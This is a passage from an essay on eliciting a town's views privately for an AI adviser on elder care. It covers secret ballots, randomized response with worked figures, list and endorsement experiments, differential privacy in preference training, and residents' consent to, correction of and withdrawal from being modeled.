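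The ballot should also let people withhold their views without anyone noticing. Openly refusing to answer, as Nora did on the forum, is evidence of a person's view. If every resident returns a paper and some leave theirs blank, nobody can tell that Nora's was blank.

A ballot reveals little about people's reasons, which the adviser may need in unusual cases, such as when the only nearby nursing home is bad. The service could leave space for comments, but in a town of 1,000, a few details about a father's illness might identify the writer.

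Voters also have to trust whoever runs the ballot. This is easy enough when they put unmarked papers in a box. But if residents vote through their accounts with the adviser, the developer could match each vote to a name, and a promise not to look may not satisfy someone in Irena's position.

### Adding chance to each answer

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed a survey method that protects people even from the person asking the questions. In the town, it would work like this:

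1. A resident spins a pointer where the interviewer can't see it.
2. With probability *p*, it lands on the sensitive statement, "Children have no duty to take in their parents." Otherwise it lands on the opposite statement, "Children have a duty to take in their parents."
3. She says yes if she agrees with the statement it landed on and no if she doesn't, without revealing which statement it was.

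Let π be the share of residents who agree with the sensitive statement and λ the share who answer yes. People who agree with it say yes when the pointer lands on it, and everyone else says yes when the pointer lands on its opposite. If everyone answers honestly, then on average

λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + π(2*p* − 1)

The developer knows *p* and can count the yes answers, so he can solve for π:

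π = (λ − (1 − *p*)) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.7 and 46 percent of residents say yes, the estimate is (0.46 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4, or 40 percent. The expected answers from the town's 1,000 residents show why one person's answer reveals much less.

| | Says yes | Says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the duty | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Accepts the duty | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

Of the 460 people who say yes, 280 reject the duty. A yes raises the chance that a resident rejects the duty from 40 percent to about 61 percent, and a no lowers that chance to 22 percent. Her answer is still some evidence of her view, but she can truthfully say the pointer might explain it.

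Setting *p* closer to one half protects people more but makes each answer less informative. At one half the answers reveal nothing, and at 1 the method is the same as asking directly. In one of Warner's examples, where half the population belongs to the sensitive group and *p* is 0.75, the researcher needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest answers to a direct question. In the town, with *p* at 0.7, the pointer's randomness alone would give the estimate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, even if everyone took part.

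Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Warner worked out the case of a population divided 60 to 40, like the town, with a sample of 1,000 and *p* at 0.7. If one in 20 members of the minority lied when asked directly, direct questions would still be more accurate on average. If one in ten lied, Warner's method would be slightly better, and if half lied, it would be far better.

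These comparisons assume that people answer honestly when they use the pointer, and they may not. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found in nine experiments that people worry others will take an innocent answer as an admission. Some of the estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and a few were negative. In the town, 180 people who accept the duty should say yes because the pointer lands on the opposite statement. If half of them said no to be safe, only 37 percent of residents would say yes, and the estimate would fall from 40 percent to 17.5. The problem disappeared when the researchers asked about behavior people considered desirable, so it is probably worst for the views people most want to hide.

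Rosenfeld and colleagues used the Mississippi referendum to compare survey methods with a known result, which is rarely possible. They phoned people who had voted in 19 counties where opposition to the amendment had been unexpectedly strong. Their version of randomized response was simpler than Warner's. Each person tossed a coin and said yes if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment, after first trying a practice question. They found that asking directly overestimated support for the amendment by about 25 percentage points, while randomized response was off by only 1.5 points.

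This version protected only people who answered yes, although people were reluctant to admit opposing the amendment. Anyone who followed the instructions and said no could not have voted for it. With Warner's pointer, neither answer is conclusive. The coin also confused some people. About 8 percent answered no to a practice question asking whether the coin had come up heads or they had voted in the election, although voting records showed that all of them had voted.

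A list experiment, the method Populace used, is easier to answer. Half of the residents would report how many of four harmless statements they agree with. The other half would get the same four plus a fifth, that children have no duty to take in their parents. If the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 40 percent agree with the fifth statement. Someone who agrees with all five reveals that she agrees with the fifth, so the developer should choose harmless statements that few people would accept together. Rosenfeld and colleagues put paying union dues on the same list as giving money to the Tea Party, a conservative movement, but their list experiment was still off by 18 points.

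They also tried an endorsement experiment, which was off by only about 3 points. It asked people to rate the state's governor, after reminding half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. If the reminder lowered his ratings, the researchers took this as a sign of opposition to the amendment. However, someone who rates a governor may not realize that she is revealing how she voted, while someone who spins a pointer knows she is giving information about a sensitive view and can refuse. The results describe only groups, but a developer who wanted to respect people's silence should choose the pointer.

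Randomized answers can also train an AI system, but the protection depends on who randomizes them. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), the system that learns from people's preferences receives only answers that may already have been flipped at random. By contrast, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained language models on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values and beliefs. Their version of randomized response first combined everyone's answers to a question into a single answer, such as the median, and then randomly changed some of these combined answers. This makes it harder to recover the survey data from the finished model but does not hide anyone's answers from whoever collected them.

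Protection also depends on the amount of noise. In terms of differential privacy, a pointer with *p* at 0.7 gives an ε of about 0.85. At an ε of 9, Qi and colleagues would expect to change fewer than one of their 1,500 training answers, which gives almost no protection. Protection also weakens when people answer repeatedly. If a resident spins the pointer for the same question in two different months and says yes both times, the chance that she rejects the duty rises to 78 percent. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that a private training method can perform about as well as an ordinary one, but it protects each record separately and leaves protecting all of a user's records together to future work.

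### Agreeing to be modeled

The developer could also ask residents for permission to infer their views and offer them a say in what the adviser does, as in the contract that Hibbard suggested. Hibbard's system would use a model of each person to rate possible futures on a scale from 0 to 1, then combine the ratings. He compares the limits of the scale to "one person, one vote." He wants to use models because real people could never evaluate so many futures, and he points out that long-married couples can often predict each other's tastes.

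A husband who can predict his wife's vote can't cast it for her unless she has asked him to. Hibbard's contract could give the system such permission. If Nora understands the offer and accepts it, she waives her privacy claim against the inferences it covers, and the developer no longer overrides her decision to keep quiet. But she can't know in advance everything the system will conclude. Someone who appoints a proxy to vote at a meeting can usually give instructions, find out how the proxy voted, and end the arrangement. Nora needs similar powers over a model that represents her views.

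Consent means little if people lose too much by refusing. Under Hibbard's stricter way of opting out, a person loses all direct influence. Under the milder one, the system still models her, though perhaps less accurately, so she has hardly refused. Hibbard also expected AI companions to be so useful that only a small percentage of people would decline them, however intrusive they were. If residents accept profiling because they need help with a sick parent, their consent shows mainly that they need the help.

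A secret ballot can give people both privacy and influence, so the town doesn't have to make them choose. A resident who refuses to be modeled should get the same quality of advice as everyone else and still be able to vote. The service should model only people who have signed up, so that those who deliberately refuse don't stand out from those who never got around to signing up.

**Correction.** Hibbard's design regularly relearns a person's values, which would help the system notice when she changes her mind. But it would relearn them by observing her, and she may think it has misread her all along. She should be able to see the view it attributes to her before it counts, and replace it with her own statement. If she would rather not say whether it is right, she should be able to delete everything about family obligations without giving a reason. Her agreement to let the model represent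 her doesn't allow it to overrule her, so her decision should stand even if the model remains confident.

**Withdrawal.** Suppose Nora agrees to be modeled and changes her mind a year later. The developer can delete her profile and stop making new inferences about her. But if he has trained the adviser on her messages, deleting them doesn't undo their effect on the model, and he can't take back the advice it has already given. He could train a new version without her messages, but doing this after each withdrawal could be expensive. A practical compromise is to retrain on a regular schedule and leave out the messages of everyone who has withdrawn. The service should tell people the schedule before they agree.

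Anonymous answers pose the opposite problem, because nobody can remove Nora's ballot from the box without knowing which one is hers. The service could give each voter a secret code for withdrawing her ballot, but her husband or employer could then demand the code and use it to check how she voted. It is probably better to tell people that they can't withdraw a vote after the count, and to hold another ballot every few years.

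People who agree to be modeled may differ from those who don't. Suppose 80 of the 100 open dissenters agree, along with 60 of the 300 silent dissenters and 300 of the 600 residents who accept the duty. Of these 440 people, 140 reject the duty, so even a perfect model of them would put dissent at 32 percent, when the rate among all residents is 40 percent. The developer could adjust for age or sex, but this would not solve the problem if, among people of the same age and sex, those with a view to hide are less willing to take part.

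Low participation does not always ruin an estimate. The Mississippi survey had a response rate of only 5.3 percent, yet the estimate from its randomized answers was close to the true result. But the researchers knew this only because the state had published the vote. The developer has no such result to check against, and if he tried to make up for this by modeling the 560 residents who had not agreed, he would be doing what they had not allowed.

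He could instead report a range. The share of the town that rejects the duty is between 14 percent, if none of the 560 reject it, and 70 percent, if all of them do. That range is too wide for a good estimate, but it may be enough for deciding how the adviser should speak. Even 14 percent is 140 people, too many for the adviser to tell families that everyone in town accepts the duty.
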